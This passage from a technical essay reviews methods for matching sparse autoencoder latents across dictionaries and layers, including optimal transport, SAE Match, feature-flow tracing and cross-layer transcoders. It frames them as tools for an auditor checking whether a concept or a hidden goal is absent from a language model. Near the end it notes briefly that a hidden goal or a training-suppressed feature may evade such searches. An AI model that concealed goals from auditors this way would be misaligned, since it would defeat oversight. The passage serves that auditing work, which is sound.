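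In one of their tests, on a tiny model trained on children's stories, two dictionaries each had a latent that was most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan assigned 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but that was only 55% of the weight the second received. An auditor starting from the first latent would find a counterpart, while one starting from the second would find that much of its weight came from other latents.

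An overall score from such a plan can hide problems with a rare concept, because rare latents usually carry little energy. In three small language models, latents that together held about 10% of the energy accounted for 28–40% of the total cost. Relative to energy, the dictionaries therefore differed most in their weak latents, where an auditor would expect to find a concept like Estonia.

### One parent and four children

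Suppose a dictionary has one latent for Estonia, the parent, which is active at strength 1 on 1,000 tokens in the test texts. A second dictionary has no such latent. It has four children, for Estonian politics, sport, cities and software, each active at strength 1 on a different 250 of those tokens. All five latents write in the same direction. The parent and any one child are active together on 250 tokens, so

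$$s_{\text{act}} = \frac{250}{\sqrt{1000 \times 250}} = \sqrt{\tfrac14} = 0.5.$$

The four children's contributions add up to exactly the parent's on every token, so nothing was lost. But with a threshold of 0.95, the auditor would report that one feature had vanished and four new ones had appeared. Using Pearson correlation would lead to the same error, since a parent active on 1% of all tokens has a correlation of 0.498 with each child.

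Suvorikova and colleagues prove more generally that if latents with the same decoder direction divide the parent's activations without overlap, each child's similarity to the parent is the square root of its share of the parent's energy. A child would need just over 90% of that energy to reach 0.95. Absorption can also put a latent below this threshold. A general latent that loses 10% of its energy to a more specific one has a similarity of $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$ to its original version. For one that loses 30%, like the Estonia latent in the earlier recall example, the similarity is 0.84.

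The matching rules give different accounts of the four children.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, starting from the parent | One child, chosen by a tie-break, at similarity 0.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, starting from the children | All four choose the parent, each at similarity 0.5 |
| One-to-one assignment | One child gets the parent, and the other three get unrelated latents or none |
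| Optimal transport, weighted by energy | The parent's weight divides equally among the four children |
| Comparison with the children's summed activation | Similarity 1 |

Weighting latents by energy lets the parent match all four children, because its 1,000 units equal their combined total of 250 each. If every latent had the same weight and the two dictionaries were equally large, the parent would have only enough weight for one child, and the plan would have to match the other three to unrelated latents.

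Even so, transport does not by itself show that nothing was lost. The cost of sending weight from the parent to a child is $2(1-0.5) = 1$, halfway to the maximum. An auditor who counted only the weight sent to partners with a similarity of 0.95 or more would get zero and again report a vanished feature. And because a plan must place all the weight somewhere, a feature that really did vanish would still be assigned to something. The plan's use is in proposing a group. The auditor can then add up the activations of the latents in the group, scaled if necessary, and compare the total with the parent:

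$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[z_{\text{parent}} \sum_k z_k\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_{\text{parent}}^2]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\sum_k z_k)^2\big]}} = \frac{1000}{\sqrt{1000 \times 1000}} = 1.$$

This comparison needs texts that the auditor did not use to choose the group, and the kind of text affects the result. If the auditor tested only on sports reports, the sport latent alone would match the parent perfectly, and the other three children would seem unrelated to the parent.

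The theorem treats the parent and its children in isolation, but in a full dictionary every latent competes for the same weight. Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of absorption, the plan sends exactly the absorbed share of the general latent's energy to the latent that absorbed it. This result holds only as the spreading penalty shrinks to zero. They caution that the fractions do not establish that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the output.

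### Comparing latents from different layers

These theorems concern two dictionaries at one location in a model. An auditor can still compare activation patterns between layers by running both dictionaries on the same tokens. Decoder directions can be compared only if the two layers share a basis, meaning that a given direction represents the same thing at both.

Because each block only adds to the residual stream, there is some reason to expect neighbouring layers to share a basis. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that stream vectors at adjacent layers are fairly similar once each layer's average is subtracted. But the similarity fades with distance. In the transformers that *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) examined, an input's vectors at distant layers were almost perpendicular.

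A concept's direction can also change from layer to layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) studied steering directions, vectors added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Only the kind built from descriptions of a risk-taking persona stayed close to a single direction, with a cosine of about 0.4–0.5 between vectors from layers 14 to 16 apart. With a cosine threshold of 0.7, even these vectors would count as different features.

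Suppose an MLP block reads Estonia along $w_1$, writes it along $w_2$ and subtracts it from $w_1$. The latents before and after the block could have an activation similarity of 1 and a decoder cosine of 0. Two directions that always occur together get the same scores, but here the model has moved one piece of information. Activation similarity can also miss connections between layers. If attention copies the information from the word "Estonia" to the end of the sentence, a later latent may be active only on the full stop. Comparing activations token by token would miss this connection, but the auditor could find it by comparing each latent's highest activation in each text.

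### Matching layers by their dictionaries' weights

Despite the doubts about decoder directions, matching by weights is attractive because it needs no texts. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, developed a method called SAE Match for this purpose. They look for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of the latents at layers $A$ and $B$ that minimises

$$\sum_j \big\lVert d_j^{A} - d_{\pi(j)}^{B} \big\rVert^2.$$

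The lengths of the vectors contribute the same total under every pairing, so the best pairing is the one with the largest sum of dot products, and finding it is an assignment problem. The main experiments also used the encoder weights and biases, although the decoder alone worked about as well and the encoder alone worked poorly.

*Parameter folding* rescales the latents before they are matched. A latent in a JumpReLU SAE is active only above its own learned threshold $\theta_j$, and these thresholds grow with depth as the residual stream's vectors get longer. Folding divides the encoder vector and bias by $\theta_j$ and multiplies the decoder vector by it, which sets every threshold to 1 and leaves the SAE's output unchanged. The length of a decoder vector then reflects how strongly the latent contributes to the output when it is active. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 2, and two candidates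 at the next layer have the same decoder direction as it does but thresholds of 2.2 and 9. With folding, the candidate with the threshold of 2.2 is the closer match. Without folding, the two candidates' decoder vectors would match equally well.

Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, with a smaller check on Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the squared distance between matched weights, how often matched latents were active together, and whether GPT-4o mini judged the latents' written descriptions to mean the same thing. They also tested skipping a layer by encoding the stream at one layer, passing each activation to the matched latent at the next, and decoding the result. They then measured how much worse the model predicted text.

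Folding improved the matches on all of these measures, and from the 10th layer on, skipping a layer this way did little damage. However, the skipping test is weak evidence that the individual matches are right, because the model did at least as well when the researchers decoded the stream with its own layer's dictionary and passed it on without any matching. Neighbouring stream vectors are similar enough that a layer can be skipped without knowing which latents correspond.

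The method failed in the early layers, where GPT-4o mini judged almost no matched descriptions to be the same. Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame uneven sparsity. The dictionaries at layers 2, 3 and 4 averaged 141, 59 and 125 active latents per token. Choosing dictionaries with more similar averages improved the reconstruction of the next layer. But the averages from layer 5 to layer 24 were already between 68 and 83, and the judged matches only began to improve after layer 10, so uneven sparsity cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions hard to compare.

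Sparsity also affected matching between later layers. Across five pairs of dictionaries for layers 20 and 21, matched latents reconstructed the next layer best at about 70 active latents per token. With fewer active latents, the dictionaries reconstructed badly, and above about 100, wrong matches added noise. An auditor who compares two layers should therefore choose dictionaries with the same width and similar sparsity. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features do not have one-to-one counterparts, and the four children are an example.

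### Matching by the tokens that activate a latent

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compare latents without comparing directions from different layers. For each latent, they take the tokens on which it is most active and record the model's activations on those tokens at one common layer. They then use optimal transport to measure the distance between two latents, which is small if one set of activations needs to move only a little to match the other. The method matches each latent to its nearest neighbour, so it does not divide a parent among its children.

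They compared it with two methods that use decoder vectors. The table gives the percentage of 100 sampled pairs that a language model judged similar.

| Model and layers | Activating tokens | Decoder cosine | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
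| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

Between neighbouring layers, decoder cosine does almost as well as the new method in GPT-2 but far worse in Gemma. The GPT-2 dictionaries describe the residual stream, while the Gemma ones describe MLP outputs, and two MLP blocks may respond to the same concept but add different directions. The figures probably overstate the new method's advantage somewhat, because the judge compared captions based on each latent's activating tokens. When the researchers replaced latents with their matches and measured reconstruction, the two methods performed almost equally well.

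Matching features one layer at a time and following the chain can give worse matches than comparing the two end layers directly. Between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2, direct matching by decoder cosine gave 20.0% similar pairs, while chaining gave 7.8%. In Gemma, the two methods were about equal between layers 12 and 25 (10.0% direct, 9.4% chained), but chaining did worse between layers 0 and 25 (8.4% direct, 4.4% chained). An auditor who traces a feature through ten layers by chaining should also compare the first and last latents directly.

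A high score on any of these measures does not show that one latent helps to produce another. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in Pythia-160M where a latent at layer 7 and a latent in layer 8's MLP output jointly predicted a latent in the stream after layer 8. They removed the MLP latent's contribution and measured the change in the predicted latent. In 88.0% of the 38,125 cases with a strong effect, both source latents had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with the latent they predicted. The figure was 53.6% in Gemma 3 4B, where they tested only the highest-ranked candidates.

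This is good evidence against using decoder cosine to trace causes. But a latent can contribute to another without being the same feature, so the result does not mean that decoder cosine misses 88% of persisting features. The threshold for a strong effect was also fairly low, at two standard deviations of the predicted latent's activation. A latent that is active at strength 1 on 1% of tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a change of 0.2 would count as strong.

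### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Researchers often treat a high cosine between two latents as proof that their dictionaries share a feature. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing either latent of such a pair changes a model's output in the same way, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors. For each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds on one layer, sampled 128 latents from each and matched them one-to-one by decoder cosine, for 2,560 pairs in total. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes in output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

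In the table, a strong match is one where the cosines between the two decoder directions and between the two encoder vectors are both above 0.7.

| Setting | All matched pairs that pass | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 304 of 512 (59%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, narrower SAEs | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) |

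No weak match passed in any of the three settings, so high cosines were necessary but not sufficient. Li also made copies of the SAEs that kept every decoder direction but swapped the encoders among the latents. Each latent and its copy had a decoder cosine of 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

The reason is visible in what the two latents add at the layer itself. If $c$ is their decoder cosine, $\rho$ their activation similarity and $r$ the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's, the squared difference between their contributions, as a share of the first latent's, is

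$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Two equally strong latents that score 0.9 on both measures have an error of $2 - 2(0.81) = 0.38$, which is above the limit of 0.25. For the parent and one of its four children, $c = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $r = 0.5$. Their error is 0.75 because the child lacks three-quarters of the parent's contribution.

Li used the same limit on this error to predict which pairs would pass, and was wrong on 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Fitted thresholds on the two cosines were wrong on 57 to 86. For DINOv2 layer 6, calculating the error took about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds to run the later layers, so an auditor can screen many pairs quickly and keep the full test for the important ones. The screening still makes some mistakes. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output, even on images not used to select it.

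Splitting did not explain most of the failures. When Li replaced the matched latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE, the number of passes in the best setting rose only from 1,790 to 1,852, and at most 11 weak matches passed in any setting. But these SAEs had equal widths, and splits like the four children are more likely when one dictionary is wider. Nobody has yet shown that the pass rates are similar for language models.

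Li's test compares dictionaries at one layer, and its results would be harder to interpret across layers. An auditor could separately remove an Estonia latent at layer 2 and its match at layer 8, then compare how each removal changes the network's output. But layers 3 to 8 may also use the information, and only the removal at layer 2 takes it away from them. The two effects could therefore differ even if both latents represent the same feature. Removing two latents at the same layer avoids this problem because both removals affect the same later layers.

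## Which features persist, appear, specialise or vanish with depth

After choosing a way to match latents, an auditor can count how many at each layer have a counterpart at the next. These counts matter when the auditor has dictionaries for only some layers. A search at two or three layers will find nearly all features if most persist through the network, but will miss many if most last only a layer or two. Published counts support both possibilities, sometimes for the same model.

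### Counting matches in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and compared every latent with every latent in the next layer's dictionary, about 6 billion pairs. They set the threshold for a match at a Pearson correlation of 0.95. A latent *disappears* if it has no match in the next layer, and *appears* if it has no match in the previous one. More than half of the latents appeared and disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to about 80% in the later layers. They suggest that early layers build up features for later use and that the model then drops them from the residual stream.

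Some latents last much longer. One for the word "panic" had a close match at every layer from 0 to 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. Long chains of matches like this can occur even when turnover is high. If half of the latents vanished at random at every step, about 1 in 32 would still last five steps, or about 770 of the 24,576 latents at a layer.

An experimenter set the threshold of 0.95 by looking at pairs of latents with their automatic labels, judging whether the two seemed to mean the same thing, and adjusting the threshold to match. But some labels were wrong. A layer-0 latent labelled "padding or cushioning" was actually active on the words "pad" and "pads", and it had a correlation of 0.99 with a layer-1 latent whose label described objects with flat surfaces. Anyone reading only the labels would have rejected this match. Such mistakes push the threshold up and inflate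 the number of latents that seem to disappear.

Pairs below the threshold can also be related. A latent for long number sequences at layer 8 had a correlation of 0.82 with one for phone numbers at layer 9. The pair counts as one disappearance and one appearance, although the second latent may be a narrower version of the first.

### Telling specialisation from disappearance

Two one-sided measures help with such cases. For an upstream latent $u$ and a latent $d$ at the next layer, Balcells and colleagues define

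$$\text{necessity} = \Pr(u \text{ active} \mid d \text{ active}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \Pr(d \text{ active} \mid u \text{ active}),$$

where "active" means at least 20% of the latent's highest activation. Suppose a latent for the Baltic countries is active on 4,000 tokens, and a latent for Estonia at the next layer is active on 1,000 of those and nowhere else. Necessity is 1, because the Baltic latent is active whenever the Estonia latent is. Sufficiency is only 0.25. As with the parent and its four children, the Pearson count would report a vanished feature and a new one. High necessity with low sufficiency suggests that the later latent is a special case of the earlier one.

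The two layer-1 latents linked to the Estonia latent each have a necessity of at least 0.999, but a true AND gate also requires the Estonia latent to be active whenever both upstream latents are, which necessity does not measure. A report of a court case in Riga might activate both the latent for the Baltic region and the one for place names and people in legal matters, without mentioning Estonia. The sample of 10 million tokens is also small for a rare concept. If the Estonia latent was active on fewer than 1,000 of them, a necessity of at least 0.999 means there were no exceptions in the sample.

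Sufficiency instead gives an OR-like pattern. One layer-0 latent responds to organisations with "Life" in their names, and another to terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". When either is active, a layer-1 latent for the term "Life" is almost certain to be active too. An auditor who looked only at layer 1 would find this broader latent but could miss that the model had distinguished the two uses at layer 0.

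Balcells and colleagues found their examples of specialisation by grouping latents with strong links across layers. One group contained the "evidence" latent at layer 2 and the court-evidence latent at layer 4. In another, a latent for the word "special" at layer 5 led to one at layer 7 for "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officials. They relied mostly on automatic labels to interpret these groups, and they have no theory of how specialisation happens.

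The model may still represent the broad feature at layer 4 even if one latent there is narrow. The layer-4 dictionary may also have a broad latent for "evidence", in which case the model has added a distinction and kept the general feature. Or it may have other narrow latents for economic and scientific evidence, whose activations together match those of the layer-2 latent. An auditor needs test texts for each subtype to tell these cases apart.

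### Looking for vanished features in the next layer

A latent may also lack a match because the next layer's dictionary failed to represent a feature the model still has. Balcells and colleagues tested this on latents whose necessity was below 0.4 with every latent at the next layer. On tokens where such a latent was clearly active, they projected the next layer's reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ onto the latent's decoder direction $d$. If the model had kept the feature and the new dictionary had missed it, $d \cdot \varepsilon$ should have grown with the latent's activation. They saw no evidence of this and suggest that the features no longer exist downstream, possibly because they split or merged.

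Finding no trace of the feature in the error $\varepsilon$ does not show that the feature is absent from the next layer. The stream is the sum of the reconstruction and the error, and the test covered only the error. Several latents at the next layer could together represent the feature, leaving nothing in $\varepsilon$. The next layer could also have rewritten the feature along a different direction, which a projection onto $d$ would miss.

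A more direct check uses the stream itself. Since each layer only adds to the stream,

$$d \cdot h_{\ell+1} = d \cdot h_\ell + d \cdot (\text{what layer } \ell+1 \text{ adds}).$$

A layer can remove a feature of strength $a$ from direction $d$ only by adding about $-a$ along $d$. An auditor can measure what the layer adds along $d$ for any latent that seems to disappear. If it adds almost nothing, the signal is still in the stream, and the latent seems to disappear because the two dictionaries differ. If the signal along $d$ has gone, the auditor can train a probe on labelled texts at the later layer to check whether the information survives along another direction.

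### Where a later latent came from

Auditors can also work backwards, starting from a latent and asking what produced it. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, did this for Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of about 16,000 latents. They took a latent from the residual stream after a layer, with decoder direction $d$, and compared it with three other dictionaries: one for the stream before the layer ($R$), one for the layer's MLP output ($M$) and one for its attention output ($A$). For each of these, the score is the highest decoder cosine that any latent reaches,

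$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \cos\big(d, d_k^{(P)}\big), \qquad P \in \{R, M, A\}.$$

They sort latents into four cases.

| Similarity to the previous stream | Similarity to the MLP or attention output | Likely history |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | *Carried*: the layer passed it on |
| High | High | *Processed*: it existed already and a block changed it |
| Low | High | *Newborn*: a block created it |
| Low | Low | *Unexplained* by these similarities |

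The thresholds for "high" and "low" similarity vary by layer, and a latent's label can depend on them. Laptev and colleagues traced a chain of latents about particle physics through the whole network. At layer 17, one latent had a cosine of 0.48 with its match in the previous stream and 0.79 with its match in the MLP output. They call it processed, since it seems to combine an existing physics theme with a new one about gauge bosons. But when they built similar chains for steering the model, they cut them wherever similarity to the previous stream fell below 0.5, a threshold that would make this latent newborn.

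"Newborn" also describes a feature's direction, and the information it carries may come from earlier layers. The MLP block that writes the new direction computes it from the existing stream. Droste and colleagues tested this dependence in Pythia-160M using 4,096 highly ranked pairs, each with one latent in the stream and one in the next MLP output. In 91.9% of the pairs, removing the stream latent changed the MLP latent by at least two standard deviations. These pairs were the most likely to show an effect, so the figure is not typical, but it shows that an MLP block's outputs can depend heavily on particular earlier latents. A feature that first becomes visible at layer 12 may therefore be a new combination of features from layer 11.

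To check the four cases against actual texts, Laptev and colleagues sampled tokens from general web pages, children's stories, mathematical writing and Python code. For every latent active in the stream, they recorded which of its three closest matches were active on the same token. The results fell into three stretches of the network:

- At layers 0–5, many latents had no active match at all, or a match only in the previous stream.
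- At layers 6–15, the mix was fairly stable.
- At layers 16–25, more and more latents had a match only in the previous stream. Matches only in the MLP output peaked around layer 18 and then declined, which suggests that the last layers create fewer new features.

Across the whole network, latents with no active match were the largest group. Some of them may reflect matching errors, and the same latent could fall into different groups on different tokens. Matches in the attention output were rare in Gemma but common in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. Laptev and colleagues suspect that the attention dictionaries they had trained for Gemma caused the difference. An auditor who relied on the Gemma results could have concluded that attention creates few features, when the dictionaries may have been poor.

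### Removing the suspected source

Laptev and colleagues also tested whether matched latents are causally linked, not just similar in direction. They removed the earlier latents, or *predecessors*, and checked whether the later latent became inactive. They used five tokens from each of 35 web texts and sampled up to 25 active latents per token at each of layers 6, 12 and 18, for a total of 13,106. They compared four ways of choosing what to remove: the single closest match, all five closest matches, one of those five at random, and the partner from a one-to-one assignment.

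Deactivation was much less successful when the researchers chose at random from the top five matches instead of using the closest one, so the closest match does contain causal information. For matches in the MLP and attention outputs, removing one worked about as well as removing five. But when a latent had active predecessors in both the previous stream and a block's output, removing five revealed causes that removing one missed. Removing one predecessor had less effect when others were active, and in most such cases the researchers had to remove all of them to switch the later latent off.

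After the removal, a latent was in many cases as likely to stay active with no identifiable predecessor as to become inactive. Laptev and colleagues take this as a sign of causes that their method misses, such as information from other tokens or from latents outside the matches. The experiment also excluded the largest group of latents, those with no active match to begin with, so its success rates apply only to latents that already had a plausible source.

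One-to-one matching cannot link a broad latent to several narrow ones, and it also fails when latents merge. If two latents at layer 5 merge into one at layer 6, it links the new latent to only one of them. Letting several later latents share a predecessor helps with splits but not with mergers. In a separate test on layers 14 and 15, Laptev and colleagues found that this looser rule also reconstructed the next layer better than one-to-one matching.

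Balcells and colleagues ran an earlier, simpler experiment in GPT-2 small. They set one latent at a time to zero, held the reconstruction error fixed, and recorded the average change in a latent at the next layer. More similar pairs tended to show larger effects, but the relation was weak, especially when similarity was measured by how often the two latents were active together. Redundancy may explain some of this weakness. If two latents at layer 3 can each activate the same latent at layer 4, removing either one alone changes little, although both are causes. An auditor who removes a single latent and sees little change therefore can't conclude that the feature has no downstream effect.

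### One dictionary for every layer

Features don't need to be matched between layers if all layers share a dictionary. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained a single SAE on residual stream vectors from every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. Each latent has the same encoder and decoder at every layer, so the researchers could see at which layers it was active. They expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream preserves information.

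For a given token, however, most latents were active at only one layer. The layer differed from token to token, so the same latent could be active at layer 3 on one word and at layer 7 on another. To measure this, they treated each latent's activation on a token as a distribution over layers and compared two variances:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J, T)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)\big]}.$$

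Here $L$ is the layer, $J$ the latent and $T$ the token. The numerator measures how widely a latent spreads over layers on a single token, and the denominator measures the same spread over all its tokens together. A latent that is equally active at layers 3 to 7 on every token has a variance of 2 in both, so the ratio is 1. A latent that is active only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 7 on the other half has variances of 0 and 4, so the ratio is 0.

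The ratio was about 1–10% in models including GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. This is strong evidence that latents in these dictionaries don't persist across many layers, but they could still persist across a few. In a 12-layer model, a latent that stayed active for three consecutive layers, starting at a random layer for each token, would have a ratio of about 7%.

The result also does not show that the model discards its features after a layer. Lawson and colleagues attribute the result to changes in how the residual stream represents information. A dictionary trained on layer 0 of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, left 7% of the variance unexplained at that layer, 38% at layer 1 and 63% at layer 2. An auditor therefore cannot reuse one layer's dictionary at the next. They also tried translating every layer into the last layer's coordinates with a learned linear map before applying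 the SAE. Latents were then active at somewhat more layers per token, but the overall finding stayed the same. Alternatively, the SAE may have learned several latents for one concept, each suited to different layers. The feature would then persist while the individual latents switched on and off.

### Why the counts disagree

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used the same GPT-2 small dictionaries as Balcells and colleagues but matched latents by decoder cosine, with a threshold of 0.3. They found the sharpest change at the start of the network instead of in the later layers. Even so, 30–40% of latents had no match at most of the later steps. In Gemma 2 2B, fewer than 5% of latents in the later layers lacked a match. By contrast, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026)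 tracked decoder directions in a model of gene activity in single cells and found that only 2–3% of latents matched one at the next layer.

| Study | Model | Rule for a match | Latents with no match at the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Pearson correlation of at least 0.95 | More than half, rising to about 80% |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Decoder cosine of at least 0.3 | 87% after layer 0, 16% after layer 1, then 30–40% |
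| Cho and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Decoder cosine of at least 0.3 | 83% after layer 0, 52% after layer 1, later under 5% |
| *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* | Single-cell model | Similar decoder directions | 97–98% |

The choice of measure explains part of the difference, because decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently, as Suvorikova and colleagues prove. The layer-0 dictionary for GPT-2 small reads the residual stream before the first block, so its latents can depend only on the token and its position. If the first block writes the same token information in new directions, a latent such as the one for "panic" keeps its activation pattern while its decoder direction changes, so it can persist when measured by activation correlation but vanish when measured by decoder cosine similarity.

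The number of matches also depends on the threshold. A cosine of 0.3 accepts directions about 73 degrees apart, while a correlation of 0.95 requires nearly identical activations. To compare whole sets of directions instead of individual latents, Cho and colleagues took the 50 directions that capture most of the variation among each layer's decoder vectors and measured how well they aligned with the next layer's, on a scale from 0 to 1. From layer 5 on, the average was 0.92 in GPT-2 small and 0.51 in Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 changes less than Gemma by this measure but more by the count of matches. The two averages are not fully comparable, since 50 directions are a smaller part of Gemma's larger stream.

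Some turnover comes from the dictionaries themselves. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal width trained on the same activations with different limits on the number of active latents. At a cosine threshold of 0.7, between 50% and 76% of latents had a match, and the share was lowest for the widest dictionaries. A quarter to a half of the latents could therefore seem to disappear even when the layer stays the same. Before attributing turnover to depth, an auditor should measure this baseline at a single layer, across two seeds and across two sparsity levels, and subtract it.

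Studies also differ in how they count latents. Balcells and colleagues count each latent in the dictionary once, whereas Laptev and colleagues count a latent every time it is active on a sampled token. Suppose one latent is active on 91 tokens and persists, while nine others are active on one token each and vanish. Then 90% of the latents vanish, but 91% of the activations persist. An auditor looking for a rare concept needs a count that includes each latent once, preferably limited to rare latents.

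These choices affect how many layers an auditor would need to search. If every latent has the same chance of disappearing at each layer, the average number of layers it lasts is one divided by that chance. At a rate of 80%, the average is 1.25 layers, and an auditor would have to search every layer. At 5%, it is 20 layers, and the searches could be far apart. Neither figure can safely be applied to another model. None of these language models has more than 8 billion parameters, so the counts provide little information about the much larger models for which auditors most want evidence of absence.

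### Choosing which layers to search

Researchers often search only some of a network's layers. *ScopeSAE* (2026) compares methods on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. It applies the single-layer methods to layer 11, about three-quarters of the way through, which it calls standard practice, and the multi-layer methods to layers 3 to 11. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) examines layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. These choices are reasonable for studying what a model represents, but they leave gaps in a search for something that may be absent. The longest gap in the second study is layers 0 to 8, counting from 0. The study would miss a feature present only in those layers, but any feature present in ten or more consecutive layers would appear in at least one layer it examines.

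The auditor does not know where the missing concept's feature would be if it existed, but can instead measure similar concepts that the model does represent. For Estonia, these could include other Baltic countries. As an invented example, suppose the auditor tests five such concepts in a 12-layer model and finds the following results.

| Reference concept | Layers where a detector meets the standard | Pattern |
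|---|---|---|
| The word "Latvian" as a spelling | 0–2 | Vanishes |
| Baltic countries in general | 2–5 | Broad, later specialises |
| Latvian politics | 6–9 | Specialised |
| Mentions of Latvia | 1–10 | Persists |
| Next word likely to be a Baltic country | 10–11 | Newborn |

To find the smallest set of layers that includes at least one from every range, the auditor selects the last layer of the range that ends first, crosses off every concept found there, and repeats with the remaining concepts. The first choice is layer 2, which covers the spelling, the Baltic countries in general and mentions of Latvia. The next is layer 9, for Latvian politics, and the last is layer 11, for the prediction of the next word. Searching only layer 9, at three-quarters depth, would have found two of the five concepts. Searching layers 3 to 9 would have missed the spelling and the prediction.

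If the auditor covers each concept at least once, some concepts can be detected in only one of the searched layers. Requiring two layers per concept raises the minimum from three layers to seven, for example layers 1, 2, 5, 8, 9, 10 and 11. Features that last only two or three layers determine this minimum. Persistent features, such as those for mentions of Latvia, don't raise it because they are already covered many times. Those extra chances to detect a concept help less if the detectors fail on the same texts.

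The plan also has to include subtypes. At layer 9 of this model, a detector for Latvian politics would not activate on Latvian sport, so the auditor needs texts on both, and on any other subtype the concept might have split into by that layer. At layer 2, a broad detector for the Baltic countries may not distinguish Estonia from Latvia, so the matched negatives matter more.

The reference concepts are only a guide, because a hidden goal may behave differently from any concept the auditor can label, and a feature that training has suppressed may persist at fewer layers than its neighbours. Where dictionaries already exist for every layer, as they do for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, the auditor should search them all. Where they don't, the auditor can train a linear probe at every layer, which takes much less compute than training dictionaries, and use the reference concepts to decide where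 to train the dictionaries. Because the concepts' layer ranges come from labelled texts at each layer, the auditor can choose the layers without deciding whether two latents at different depths are the same feature.

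## Dictionaries that span several layers, and when they misreport the computation

Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can use one latent for a feature at many layers, so an auditor doesn't have to match latents between separately trained SAEs. The auditor can search one dictionary instead of twelve for a latent that represents Estonia. But in training, these dictionaries can merge steps that the model carries out separately. A concept that the model uses at one of those steps may then have no latent.

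### One latent instead of a chain

Lindsey and colleagues explain the purpose of crosscoders with an invented example. Two features are present in the residual stream at five consecutive layers, and from the third layer on, a third feature is also present, which MLP blocks compute from the first two. Separate SAEs for each layer would have 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents for these features, and most of the links between them would show only that a feature had carried over to the next layer. An ideal crosscoder would have three latents, one for each feature.

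A crosscoder trained on all the layers of an 18-layer model reached a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. This suggests that the layers share a lot of structure. However, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach a given loss. Most latents had their longest decoder vector at one layer and shorter ones at the layers around it, and the vectors' directions changed considerably with depth. A crosscoder can follow a feature whose direction changes because it only needs the feature to be active on the same inputs at each layer.

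Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used CLTs to follow a model's computation from prompt to output. They replaced the MLP blocks with a CLT's predictions and called the result a *replacement model*. For a single prompt, researchers can calculate how much each latent in this model contributes to later latents and to the output, and draw these contributions as an *attribution graph*.

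A CLT can shorten the paths in a graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph built with per-layer transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The CLT replaced them all with latents at layer 1. For a capital-city analogy like this one, the average path from prompt to output was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT. Shorter paths are easier to read, and a missing latent is less likely to break them.

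But the per-layer graph also showed the Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced one another. The CLT graph showed none of this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the model itself does this, the CLT is *mechanistically unfaithful*, meaning that it gets the right result through steps the model doesn't use. They also made the same changes to the original model and to the replacement model, with the latter corrected for its errors on each prompt. One layer later, the effects in the two models were similar, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

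### Layers in parallel and layers in sequence

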